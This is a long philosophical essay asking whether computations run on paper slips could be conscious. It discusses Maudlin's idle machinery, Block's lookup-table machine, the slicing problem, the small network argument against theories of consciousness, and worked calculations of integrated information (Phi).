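Ma and Kanai agree that labels depend on an observer, but argue that some features of a computation do not. They propose two requirements for a computation to matter to consciousness. It must stay the same when we rename the system's states, and it must consist in how the system's parts constrain one another, which we can discover by changing one part and watching the rest. They call this view intrinsic computational functionalism. They present the two requirements as necessary for experience, but not sufficient.

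Suppose we read every 0 on the slips as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Under the rule, a slip's next mark is then 1 if the other two *agree*. Lerchner is right that nobody can say which reading is correct. But on either reading, changing the mark on slip two changes what comes next on slips one and three. A claim about what will happen if we change slip two can therefore be false, whichever reading we choose.

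Lerchner could reply that choosing which changes to test already means choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that changing the labels leaves the predictions the same, but choosing different parts and tests changes them, and some of the new predictions turn out wrong. This seems a good answer, at least for the slips. If a machine replaced the clerk, the marks would still affect one another without anyone reading them.

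Their account still leaves us to decide where the system ends. With paper this matters because a boundary that excludes the clerk also excludes the cause of every change. A system may also have several real divisions into parts, at different scales. Shagrir argues that one system can implement several automata at once and so, on a computational theory, might have several minds. Ma and Kanai want the system's own dynamics to determine the right scale, but they mention several ways to measure this without choosing one.

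### Machinery that never moves

All these replies to Putnam depend on what a system would do in circumstances that don't arise. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the states the automaton actually goes through. If your experience during the next second depends only on what happens in that second, a trace might be enough for that experience.

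Tim Maudlin had already based an argument on this worry in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). He imagined a machine called Olympia that goes through one sequence of steps fixed in advance. Extra machinery would take over if anything departed from the sequence, but nothing does, so it never moves.

We can do the same with the slips. A roller stamps them with 100, then 011, then 011 again. A clerk is asleep in the next room, and a catch on each slip would wake him if its mark differed from the planned one. He would then stop the roller and apply the rule. With the clerk there, any of the eight starting patterns would lead to the right result, as would a change to any one slip, whereas without him only the planned run would come out right.

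So the sleeping clerk turns a device that merely stamps marks into one that carries out the computation. If this computation were enough for an experience, hiring him would start the experience and locking his door would end it, even though the slips, ink and roller do the same things either way. Maudlin finds it unacceptable that motionless machinery could make such a difference. A computational functionalist who agrees must give up the requirement that ruled out the rock.

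One can answer that the sleeping clerk affects what the system is like now, just as a vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Functionalists already define mental states partly by what those states *would* cause. This sounds right for beliefs, since you believe that Paris is in France even while thinking of something else. It is harder to accept for a throbbing headache, which happens at a particular time and shouldn't depend on whether a door in the next room is locked.

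Kanai and Ma (2026) reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that idle parts don't count. What a system would do in other circumstances matters only if the parts responsible are also helping to produce its present state. When a clerk updates the slips by hand, slip two counts because a different mark on it would change the other slips, and because the clerk reads it and writes on it in every actual round. The sleeping clerk contributes nothing to the actual run, so hiring him can't make the system start carrying out a computation.

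This reply keeps what was right in Chalmers's answer to Putnam, but it needs more support than Kanai and Ma give it. They say an idle part fails their test of responding to interventions, but the sleeping clerk passes it, because he wakes as soon as anybody changes a mark. Only the separate requirement that a part be active excludes him, and they would have to explain why a neuron that stays silent for a second still counts as part of the brain's organization. Perhaps the neuron's silence affects what its neighbours do, while the clerk's sleep affects nothing. That distinction would be reasonable, but it still has to be made precise.

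Under this demand, the form of a paper system's rule book would matter. A clerk can work from four lines, which give a slip's next mark for each possible pair of marks on the other two slips. On the run from 100, he uses all four lines within two rounds. A clerk with the eight-line table for whole patterns uses only two of his lines, and the other six are as idle as the sleeper. In Block's hollow head, where each little man carries out one line of a vast table, almost all the men would be idle. Kanai and Ma could therefore deny that Block's men would have your experiences and still accept that a paper brain with a slip for each synapse might.

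Even if Maudlin's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that paper feels nothing. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that someone could reject computational functionalism and still think a digital machine is conscious because of some physical feature of its hardware. Someone could take the same view of paper and ink, though it is hard to think of a promising feature.

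### A table and a process

The requirement that inner parts match also excludes some systems that behave perfectly. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a huge team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party's contributions are sensible. The team might base that party's answers on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After your reply, it finds those that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

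The machine would answer sensibly whatever you typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to somebody who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The player's moves are excellent, but he didn't think of them. Block would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us, because he objects to how this machine produces its answers.

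No such machine could exist. If you had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of thirty turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the universe. But the machine is still a counterexample to the claim that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence, which is all Block needs. His argument here is about intelligence, not experience. Anyone who thinks experience depends on how a system works inside can use the machine to make the same point about experience, though someone who thinks behaviour is enough for experience would reject it.

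Kanai and Ma compare a table with a process in a case small enough to work through. On paper, it needs two slips, X and Y, and an input that somebody supplies in each round. X takes over Y's old mark. Y becomes 1 if X's old mark differs from the input, and 0 otherwise. An observer sees only X. A clerk could produce X's marks in any of these ways:

- He erases X and Y in each round and writes the new marks on the same slips.
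- He writes each round's marks on a fresh line and leaves the old lines alone.
- He looks up the inputs so far in a book that lists X's mark for every possible series of inputs.

The observer can't tell these methods apart. (A printout of one run would match them only for one series of inputs.) For twenty rounds, the book needs more than a million entries for each starting pattern, while the other two methods need only the rule.

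Now suppose we want to know what would happen if Y were always 1. With the erasable slips, we hold one slip fixed. With the fresh lines, we have to change Y's mark on line after line. In the book there is no Y to change. Kanai and Ma conclude that the three have different internal structures, and that the book lacks the structure of the original even though it gives all the right answers. The fresh lines lack one component that persists and affects itself over time. (Circuits that are "unfolded" in this way are the basis of a separate argument about whether anyone could test theories that care about the difference.)

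Kanai and Ma don't say whether a persisting component matters to experience. If it does, a clerk with an eraser might create a feeling that a clerk with a fresh pad could never create by doing the same sums. That would be surprising, and the way computers store numbers is a reason to doubt it. Pruss (2004) notes in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* that a computer may store the digits of a single number on different memory chips, move them to a disk and later put them back somewhere else. We don't usually think this changes the program. If "the latest mark in the Y column" can count as a part, the fresh lines have the same parts as the slips. The book still fails this more generous standard because it has no Y column.

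### Cutting a computer lengthwise

Even if we know that a system carries out the right computation, we may not know how many times it does it. In *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) imagine a computer made of water pipes, where a stream represents 1 and an empty pipe represents 0. In one kind of junction, two streams that meet fall into a cup and flow out through the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past the cup into a drain, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Swapping the drain and the output pipe makes the output 1 only if exactly one input is 1. These two junctions are enough to build the logic of any digital computer.

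Each junction works the same way at every depth, so a thin sheet can split every stream along its direction of flow, leaving two shallower computers side by side. Food colouring on one side never reaches the other. Both halves go through the same states as the original did, without any added water. If the original had an experience, this raises the question of how many experiences there are now.

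If every physical instance of the computation has its own experience, there are two experiences. Kanai and Ma take this view of copies in general, since two similar brains don't make one person. But then we could keep slicing, and create or remove whole minds by moving sheets in and out. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". They expect many people to balk at it, because one might think the amount of experience should be related to the amount of matter.

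If the type of computation is what counts, there is still only one experience, which both halves share. But once the halves begin to differ, a second mind might appear with the smallest difference, or only when the difference reaches a certain size. Either way, a tiny change doubles the number of minds, so the exploit works again. The second mind might instead arrive by degrees, but then defenders of the view have to explain what it means for there to be one and a third subjects. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts such fractions.) The view also has the odd moral consequence that if three people are suffering in slightly different ways, we could reduce the number of sufferers to one by making their states identical.

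The same puzzle arises for paper. If a black slip stands for 1 and a white slip for 0, cutting every slip in half produces two piles that show the same pattern, and one clerk could update them in turn. A functionalist who counts minds by counting instances of a computation will say that cutting the paper can turn one mind into two.

This is strange, but I don't think it is a strong objection, because we needn't assume that minds are conserved. Cutting a bar magnet in half produces two complete magnets, each with a north and a south pole, without adding any iron. An anaesthetist can end a rich experience with a small dose of a drug. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy themselves say that theorists may accept the exploit, as long as they deal with its ethical consequences.

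They would rather look for a theory on which each half, after slicing, has less of what consciousness consists in. If consciousness consisted in the energy and shape of a physical field, each half would have less energy than the whole, just as each half of the magnet is weaker. On such a theory, the pattern of marks on a paper brain would not by itself be a reason to think the paper has experiences.

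Pruss argues that functionalists face a worse difficulty, since they must count three minds where there are plainly two. In his example, two identical systems run in step. Each part of one forms a pair with the matching part of the other, and each pair counts as a single part of a larger system. If the members of any pair ever disagree, that pair is broken and the larger system is dead. While the two systems stay in step, the larger one follows the same rule as each of them, so it seems to be a third mind. With the two piles of slips, each pair would be a slip and its twin in the other pile.

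One can object that the third system exists only in the description, since neither pile changes its behaviour when the other goes wrong. Pruss anticipates this and adds a man called Black, who watches both systems and will blow them up if they ever differ. They never differ, so he never acts. Black's readiness makes "broken" a real condition, but like Maudlin's motionless machinery, he matters only for what he would do. If parts that never act don't count, he can't create a third mind. Functionalists who reply to Maudlin that idle machinery does count will find it much harder to explain why Black doesn't.

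## Whether very simple systems could have experience

By Chalmers's standard, the three slips and their clerk carry out a tiny computation. Whether they feel anything depends on whether such a small computation can be the kind that gives rise to experience. Scientists have proposed various kinds of brain activity as the source of experience, and a system with only a few parts can do several of the things they describe.

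In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) discuss models of consciousness. For each one, they describe a network of a few neurons that fits the model but that most people would not want to call conscious. They conclude that the models all leave something out.

### From two neurons to nine

One proposal, which Herzog and colleagues attribute to Lamme, is that recurrent processing produces experience. Processing is recurrent when signals return to the neurons they came from, instead of only passing forward. Two neurons connected to each other are enough for recurrence. Two slips of paper are also enough if, in every round, each is given the mark the other had in the previous round, so that 10 becomes 01 and then 10 again.

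Other scientists emphasize neurons that fire in synchrony, which three interconnected neurons can do. Three slips can also change in synchrony under a new rule: a slip's next mark is 1 if the other two are both 0, and 0 otherwise. Slips that start at 000 then alternate between 111 and 000 for as long as the clerk keeps working.

In Stephen Grossberg's model, neurons compete until one suppresses the others. The winner and the neurons that supply its input then sustain each other's activity, a state he calls resonance. The smallest version has three input neurons, three competing neurons that each connect to all three inputs, and perhaps a seventh that controls vigilance (roughly, how closely an input must match what the network has learned). According to Herzog and colleagues, these seven neurons are enough for learning and working memory.

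Even a thermostat has the closed loop of perception and action that experience may require. It needs only a sensory neuron connected to an output neuron that switches a heater on and off. Signals travel only forward through this network, but the heater closes the loop by warming the air that the sensory neuron measures.

The most elaborate example concerns a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. The measure identifies a group of neurons that is only loosely connected to the rest of the network and has many possible internal states. Herzog and colleagues arrange nine neurons in three clusters of three, with very weak connections between clusters. A string of binary digits describes each neuron's state. The neurons in a cluster settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, and each later digit takes half as long as the one before. With ten digits,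 each neuron has 1,024 possible states, and a cluster agrees on all ten digits in just under 200 milliseconds.

Living neurons could hardly do this, since the tenth vote would last about 0.2 milliseconds, less than a nerve impulse. The example is more realistic for slips of paper, unless the timing itself matters, because a clerk can write ten digits on a slip and take as long as necessary over each vote.

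These networks are counterexamples only to theories that treat the feature as sufficient for experience. Grossberg claims that all conscious states are resonant, not that all resonant states are conscious, so a resonant network that feels nothing doesn't refute him, though he still has to explain what makes some resonant states conscious. The argument is a stronger objection to Lamme, who treats recurrent processing as sufficient. It also assumes that the small networks feel nothing. That assumption rests on intuition, though the earlier objections weakened intuitions about very small systems the least.

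### Were the theories only about brains?

A theorist could reply that a theory of consciousness in brains has no consequences for thermostats or paper. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) comes close to this reply. It is a comment on *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (2020), in which Doerig, Schurger and Herzog made the small network argument one of four criteria for judging theories. The comment objects that most of these criteria concern whether systems are functionally equivalent, whereas empirical theories of consciousness are about mechanisms.

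This doesn't help much against the small networks, because they contain the proposed mechanisms. Two neurons that excite each other are a recurrent system, not just something that produces the same output as one. Restricting a theory to living tissue doesn't exclude them either, since somebody could grow two connected neurons in a dish. Herzog and colleagues think similar considerations apply to theories that tie consciousness to biological tissue or to a particular type of synapse.

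Some leading theorists don't want the restriction. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by proponents of five theories. In it, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene holds that a machine could in principle have the architecture that underlies conscious processing, and the summary of Lamme's theory allows that even insects could share the basic mechanisms of experience.

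A more modest version of the reply works better. Recurrence might determine whether a brain that is already awake and intact sees a picture or misses it, just as turning a key starts a car only if the lock is connected to the rest of the car. This version avoids the small network argument, but we can't use it to judge whether three slips of paper, or enough to match a whole brain, could be conscious.

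### Adding what is missing

If the small networks feel nothing, a theorist can look for a further condition that they fail to meet, such as attention. People do much of their driving automatically and may consciously notice a traffic sign only when they have to think about their route. But a network can have a simple kind of attention if it receives one extra input from a second, possibly very small, group of neurons. Requiring cognition in general doesn't rule out simple systems either, since a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without any experience. Some experiments also suggest that attention and cognition can occur unconsciously in humans.

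Another candidate is size. Herzog and colleagues imagine a line of 10¹⁰ neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. They see no obvious reason to think this line is better able to produce consciousness than a line of three.

The example is less convincing than it looks. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a single row of squares and moves one square at a time. A long row of fairly simple units that affect only their neighbours can therefore carry out calculations that three units can't, and a computational functionalist might well think the long row is a better candidate for consciousness. But the row can do these calculations only if its units follow a suitable rule and start in a suitable pattern, so Herzog and colleagues are still right that the number of units alone isn't enough. Doerig and colleagues give a clearer example, in which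 millions of neurons all do the same thing and the whole network therefore behaves like a single neuron.

Complexity is more promising, but "complex" needs a definition. Even three neurons can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically, depending on how they are connected. Herzog and colleagues don't deny that complexity matters, but they ask which kind of connections, or how much complexity on which mathematical measure, is sufficient for consciousness, and why.

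They also suggest that some of the proposed features may be necessary in brains only because of the physical limits of neurons. Experience often seems to begin several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus, but a neuron's membrane holds a signal only briefly, so a brain needs recurrent connections to keep the information available long enough. This would explain why recurrence accompanies experience in brains even if it doesn't produce experience. Slips of paper wouldn't need recurrence for this purpose because ink lasts for years.

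### A criterion for theories

Herzog and his co-authors had suggested in 2007 that the small network argument could serve as a benchmark for any model of consciousness. Doerig and colleagues developed this into a checklist, which they applied to 13 theories. They ask four questions about a theory:

- Does it explain cases that have an unconscious alternative, such as a picture that people sometimes see and sometimes miss?
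- If experience depends on how a system's parts are wired, and not just on its inputs and outputs, how could an experiment support or refute the theory?
- Does it imply that tiny networks are conscious, and if so, how does it deal with that?
- Does it tell us which systems other than awake humans are conscious?

A theorist can answer the third question by explaining what the tiny networks lack, or by accepting that they are conscious and giving a principled reason for counting them and not other systems. Doerig and colleagues don't think a theory should be discarded because it has no good answer yet. But they warn against treating an added condition as a small repair, because the condition may explain more about consciousness than the original mechanism does.

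They find that the third and fourth questions are difficult to answer satisfactorily together. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when a central system broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. If fitting that description is enough, two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent centre qualify, and the immune system arguably does too. *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism* quotes a similar point, that three neurons are enough to distinguish "local" from "global" recurrent processing. Dehaene describes the human workspace as a highly distributed system with long-distance connections. Requiring long connections would exclude the tiny network, but it is hard to see why their length should matter in a machine.

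According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. These theories face the same difficulty. If any two-stage calculation counts as such a representation, then any two-stage program is conscious. If the representation has to be a thought in the everyday human sense, we need to know what makes something a thought before we can say which animals or machines have thoughts.

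Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, answer that an intermediate position is possible. In their version of higher-order theory, the relevant mechanism must distinguish sensory activity that the system generates itself from activity caused by something outside it, distinguish meaningful signals from noise, and send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They think these requirements clearly exclude a hierarchy of a few nodes.

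The first two tasks probably exclude few systems. A neuron that fires when a sensor is active, but stays silent when it receives a copy of the system's own command, does a crude version of the first. Another that fires only when two sensors agree filters out some noise. Nobody knows how to build the general system for belief and decision from a few neurons, and Michel and Lau call that requirement the most important. Their reply succeeds against the small networks, but they then have to explain why monitoring one's own senses produces experience only when a reasoner receives the results.

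Three slips of paper would fail this test, but a paper brain might pass it. Michel and Lau accept that a system with the same inner workings as ours could be conscious in principle, but they say it would have to mimic us in real time, and that hardware able to do so might be essentially biological. If they think experience itself requires real-time operation, and are not only describing an engineering problem, their view excludes every paper brain too.

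Wiese, in *Minimal models of consciousness*, suggests a different use for small networks. Wiese uses "minimal model of consciousness" to mean a model that is itself minimal, not a model of the simplest possible experience. The model may leave out the details of neurons, be deliberately distorted to make calculations easier, or cover only some of the relevant factors. It doesn't have to be conscious. Doerig and colleagues mention a six-neuron model of how perception alternates between two pictures when each eye sees a different one. It explains the alternation, but they don't count it as a model of consciousness.

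Some minimal models specify only conditions that are necessary for consciousness. Such a model could show that paper isn't conscious, if paper fails one of the conditions, but it can't show that paper is conscious. Wiese warns that these conditions can be too general to be useful. A network with a single unit might model a condition that every conscious system meets, but we would learn nothing from it. But a condition that is too specific is less likely to be necessary.

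Wiese considers the networks of Herzog and colleagues too uninformative to be useful minimal models, though they weren't meant to be. Wiese suggests that we could perhaps judge a theory by whether the smallest model that fits its core claims is still informative. An advantage of this test is that we don't first have to decide whether two neurons feel anything. Two connected neurons illustrate recurrence well, but we learn very little from them about seeing red, which is a reason to think that Lamme's theory is incomplete even if the neurons have some faint experience.

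### A trace of experience

A theorist can also accept that the small networks are conscious, but only to a minute degree. Herzog and colleagues attribute this response to Lamme. Lamme's *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) lists how to deal with panpsychism among the problems that theories face.

Doerig and colleagues object that nobody can check whether such a theory draws the line in the right place. In humans, we can compare what happens when someone reports seeing a picture with what happens when the same person reports missing it, but a system of two neurons can't give such reports. Doerig and colleagues therefore think that any criterion for deciding which small systems are conscious will be arbitrary unless there is a principled argument for it.

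We often extend well-tested theories to cases we can't observe, so a theory of consciousness tested on humans may also apply to very simple systems. But rival theories could fit the human evidence equally well and still disagree about those systems. A thermostat has no experience if experience requires recurrence within a network, because its signals only travel forward, but it may have some if experience requires only a loop of perception and action. Anyone who attributes experience to the thermostat therefore needs reasons beyond the human evidence for choosing between these theories.

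Herzog and colleagues raise a different problem. Suppose two three-neuron networks, each with its own tiny consciousness, become connected. The two consciousnesses might merge into one, or they might stay separate, as some people think happens in patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Or new groups of neurons might form, each with its own consciousness.

Suppose that any group of two or more slips of paper that all affect one another has an experience. Three such slips then contain four conscious groups, the three pairs and the whole set, so two separate sets of three contain eight. If the clerk changes the rule so that all six slips affect one another, there are 57. Doerig and colleagues point out that a brain, which has billions of neurons, might contain billions of conscious subsystems. A theorist would have to explain which of them is you, or give up the idea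 that you have a single consciousness.

Joining two networks also raises a problem for people who don't believe in traces of experience. Anyone who thinks that separated hemispheres have two streams of experience has to say what would happen to those streams if a surgeon could reconnect the hemispheres. This question rarely arises if experience requires something like a whole hemisphere, but if two neurons are enough, it arises wherever two neurons meet. The idea of a trace could still be right, but it is incomplete without a rule for counting subjects.

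### Adding slips one at a time

Suppose a clerk starts with one slip and adds more, connected by suitable rules, until there are 10¹⁴ and the system matches a human brain. Suppose also that the finished paper brain is conscious. There are three main views about what happens as the slips are added.

If there is a sharp threshold, adding one particular slip makes the difference between no experience and some. Lamme's theory suggests that this could be the second slip, because two is the fewest that can affect each other. But even this is uncertain, since a single slip whose mark flips in every round depends on its own earlier mark, and someone could count that as a loop. A threshold at the billionth slip would be much harder to explain, because nothing else important need change there. Dehaene's theory does include a sudden change, called ignition, when a signal becomes strong enough for the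 workspace to amplify and broadcast it. But ignition determines which information becomes conscious in a system that already has a workspace, not how many parts a workspace needs.

If the boundary is vague, as Mogensen suggested for the replacement of neurons, perhaps a hundred slips of paper clearly feel nothing, a trillion clearly feel something, and for a million there is no definite answer. This again requires accepting borderline cases of experience. Our difficulty imagining a toothache that neither definitely hurts nor definitely doesn't is only weak evidence against such cases, since anyone who can examine their own toothache clearly has one.

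If experience comes in degrees, adding slips in the right way gives the system more of it. Doerig and colleagues note that consciousness seems to increase gradually as people pass from coma or anaesthesia through drowsiness to full alertness, but they consider it unclear how far to trust that impression. It is also unclear what would increase as the clerk added slips. A drowsy person may be less alert, have fainter experiences, or notice fewer things at once, and these are different changes. Three slips can form so few patterns that any experience they had would presumably contain very little, but it need not be faint.

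Consciousness could come in degrees and still have a threshold. Some dimmer switches click on before the light starts to brighten, and experience could likewise begin at a certain number of slips of paper and grow from there. Evidence that people can be more or less conscious therefore doesn't show that three slips are slightly conscious. That conclusion also requires any threshold to be no higher than three slips, which observing drowsy people can't establish.

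## Number of parts and pattern of interaction

If size alone doesn't make a network conscious, perhaps "complex interaction" does, but we can't tell which systems qualify until we define the phrase. Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most precise attempt to define it. Its quantity Φ is meant to measure how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, and therefore how conscious the system is.

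Tononi and his colleagues start from experience rather than the brain. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. It exists for whoever has it, is specific and unified, and has definite borders and a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart of each property. Unity means, for example, that when you see a white wall, you don't experience its left side separately from its right. Its physical counterpart is a set of parts that would lose some of their influence on one another if you divided them into independent groups.

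Proponents of integrated information theory describe the step from experience to physics as an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. Aaronson complains that even someone who accepts the properties can't derive Φ from them. He asks why we should compare divisions into two groups rather than three, and why the formula keeps changing if the properties determine it.

The theory's best-known example is the photodiode. In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) explains how Tononi compares a photodiode with a person when both face a dark room. The photodiode can distinguish only dark from light, so it rules out one alternative. The person also rules out everything else he or she could have seen, such as a room with blue elephants running around in it. Tononi thinks this difference explains why the person is so much more conscious.

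Searle objects in The New York Review of Books that a photodiode contains information only for somebody who knows what it does. Koch and Tononi reply in the same exchange that by information they mean differences that matter to the system itself. The three slips support this reply, since changing one mark changes the next marks whether or not anybody can read them. Searle's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if integrated information doesn't depend on an observer, he sees no reason why a system that has it should feel anything. Cerullo likewise doubts that ruling out alternatives produces consciousness. He says that brains do rule out alternatives, but that their function is to represent information.

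### Calculating Φ

Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified definition of Φ that we can work through by hand:

1. Divide the system's parts into two groups, A and B.
2. Keep the marks in B as they are, give A random marks, and apply the rule once. Measure in bits how unpredictable B's new marks are. (A mark that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has one bit of unpredictability.)
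3. Do the same in the other direction, with random marks in B, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system, and choose the division with the lowest sum relative to the number of parts in the smaller group. Φ is the sum for that division.

The comparison with the smaller group's size is needed because a group of one can't send or receive much. Without it, separating a single part from the rest would often give the lowest sum, however well integrated the system was.

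Suppose the three slips show 1, 0, 0. Under their original rule, a slip's next mark is 1 if the other two differ and 0 if they match. We first divide the slips into slip one and the other two. If we keep slips two and three at 0 and toss a coin for slip one, both of the others take whatever mark the coin gives. Their new marks always agree, so together they carry one bit about the toss. If we instead keep slip one at 1 and toss coins for the other two, they differ half the time, so slip one's next mark also carries one bit. The total is 2 bits. The other two ways of dividing the slips give the same total, so Φ is 2 bits. If each slip only copied itself, neither group would affect the other and Φ would be 0.

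The result can depend on the marks as well as the rule. Under the other rule described earlier, a slip becomes 1 only if the other two are both 0, and slips that start at 000 alternate between 000 and 111. The same calculation gives about 1.81 bits when all three show 0 and 0.81 when all three show 1. If Φ measured consciousness, this system would alternate between being more and less conscious from one round to the next.

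### What the 2023 version adds

The current theory uses two quantities. Small phi measures how strongly a set of parts forms a single system and determines which sets have experiences. Capital Φ measures how much experience such a set has.

To find small phi, one identifies the state that the system's present state is most likely to lead to and the state most likely to have led to it. Each state's score is its probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which the connection raises a probability above chance. Slips that show 011 are certain to show 011 next. Two of the eight possible starting patterns lead to 011, so its probability by chance is a quarter, and the score for the effect is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. The slips could have come from either 011 or 100, each with a probability of a half, so the score for the cause is ½ × log₂ 4 = 1.

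The next step is to replace some of the connections with random noise. If slip one receives noise from the others, its next mark is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the probability of 011 falls from 1 to ½. This cut loses one unit on the effect side and half a unit on the cause side, and the smaller loss counts. Small phi is the loss from the cut whose loss is smallest relative to the number of connections it breaks.

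A system needs both a cause and an effect within itself. When the three slips start at 100, they have no such cause, because no pattern leads to 100 under the original rule and somebody outside the system must have written it. By the 2023 definition, the slips therefore have no experience as a whole at the start, although their simplified Φ is 2 bits. Systems that pass signals only forward fail for a similar reason, since their later parts never affect the earlier ones.

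To calculate capital Φ, one examines every subset of the parts. Each subset may have its own cause and effect that can't be reduced to those of its members, and the causes and effects of different subsets may overlap. Φ is the sum of the values for all these causes, effects and overlaps. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, six units form a ring in which each copies the one before, and Φ is 7.65. In another, six units with different roles form a densely connected lattice with more than 1.5 million overlaps, and Φ is 11,452, about 1,500 times higher with the same number of parts.

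Idle parts can also affect Φ. In a network of five units, Φ was 22.26 with one particular unit switched on and somewhat lower with it off. When the researchers disabled that unit so that it couldn't respond to anything, Φ fell to 3.35. This bears on Maudlin's argument about machinery that never moves. A clerk who sleeps but would wake if a mark were wrong is like a unit that is off, and locking his door is like disabling the unit. A follower of IIT can therefore accept that locking the door might affect experience, a conclusion Maudlin found unacceptable.

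Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, because the number of subsets and cuts grows exponentially with the number of units. A typical worked example has three to six units, according to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025).

### A matrix, a grid and a line

Aaronson grants that a conscious system might need a large Φ, but he denies that a large Φ could be enough. His counterexample is a system that repeatedly updates a list of n whole numbers, each from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime larger than n. Each step replaces every number with the remainder left when a weighted sum of all n numbers is divided by p. The weights come from a fixed table, or matrix.

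He begins with a matrix that turns the coefficients of a polynomial into its values at n points. Any group of outputs then depends on any group of inputs as heavily as it possibly could. This is so thorough that every division of the system ties for the lowest relative sum, and the definition doesn't say which to use. Aaronson therefore keeps only half the rows of the matrix and uses each twice. The lowest relative sum now comes from cutting the list in half so that duplicate rows stay together. Each half receives (n/4) log₂ p bits from the other, so

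Φ = (n/2) log₂ p.

With n near 10¹⁴, the system's Φ exceeds any plausible value for a human brain. Aaronson also notes that he had to make the system *less* integrated to give it a definite and enormous Φ, which suggests that something is wrong with the measure. Engineers use polynomials in this way to correct errors on CDs and DVDs, and he doesn't believe that starting a DVD player creates a mind.

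Aaronson points out that some error-correcting codes spread information almost as widely as a circuit that connects every part to every other, although each output depends on only a few inputs. His argument therefore doesn't require real circuits to be fully connected. The 2023 version of IIT does exclude a decoder that only passes signals forward, so a follower of IIT needn't accept that the DVD player is conscious. But it wouldn't exclude a circuit that kept feeding its outputs back in, and Tononi has not tried to avoid the conclusion that such circuits are conscious.

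The grid that Tononi accepts as conscious is a flat square of XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, as each of the three slips does. In a larger version, each gate combines the signals of its neighbours. Aaronson notes that Φ for a grid of n gates is about √n, whereas for a single line of gates it stays tiny however long the line is. This is because, if we cut a grid of a million gates in half, about 1,000 signals cross the cut in each direction, one for each row, whereas only one crosses in each direction in a line of a million gates.

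The table gives the simplified Φ for five systems that each have a million parts.

| System | Φ in bits |
|---|---|
| Each part copies itself | 0 |
| A ring in which each part copies the one before | 2 |
| A line of XOR gates | 2 |
| A square grid of XOR gates | about 2,000 |
| Aaronson's matrix | about 10 million or more |

IIT thus explains why adding neurons to a line, as Herzog and his co-authors imagined, would not make it conscious. But it also implies that a grid would be conscious. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson says he could tolerate a theory that attributed a little consciousness to nearly everything, but he objects to one that attributes more to a grid than to a person and none to a line. He compares this to a theory of heat on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder.

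Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, describes an even less promising candidate. One sheet of squares holds inputs, all 0. A second sheet above it holds outputs, and each output is 1 if the input below it or any of that input's neighbours is 1. The outputs never affect the inputs, yet the simplified Φ grows with the width of the sheets. This is a good objection to the simplified measure, but the 2023 version of the theory gives the two sheets as a whole a small phi of zero because influence passes only one way. The XOR grid is a better counterexample because its gates affect one another in both directions.

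It is also unclear what the grid would have more of. In the exchange that Horgan collected, Pautz considers whether "ten times as conscious" could mean ten times as many experiences, or experiences ten times as intense, and doubts that Tononi means either. Counting the possibilities an experience rules out does not help either, since Pautz thinks even the experience of a blank wall rules out infinitely many. The 2023 version defines the amount as the total of a system's causes, effects and overlaps, but we would still need a reason to think this total corresponds to an amount of feeling.

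### The blank wall

Tononi tries to make the conscious grid more believable by asking us to look at a blank screen. In a passage Aaronson quotes, Tononi says the experience seems empty but contains a great deal. We are aware of many locations, which ones are left or right of others, and how far apart they are, without calculating anything. He argues that some physical mechanism must account for these relations, and that the connections in a grid can do so whether its elements are on or off.

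Aaronson replies that seeing a wall feels like something, but it doesn't follow that being a wall does. He later says he didn't mean to attribute such a crude inference to Tononi, but couldn't find a better reading of the passage. His more interesting reply is that looking at a rope also gives us an experience of points in order, with some to the left of others and some in between. If the structure of our experience of a surface is evidence that a grid is conscious, he asks, why isn't the structure of our experience of a rope evidence that a line is conscious?

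Tononi could answer that he means grids in our brains, not walls and ropes. A grid-like part of the cortex might give our experience its spatial character and also account for the rope. Albantakis reports that researchers have since developed this idea in detail. They match the causes and effects in a grid to the way regions of space contain, touch and combine with one another, and use one-way grids to explain why time seems to flow.

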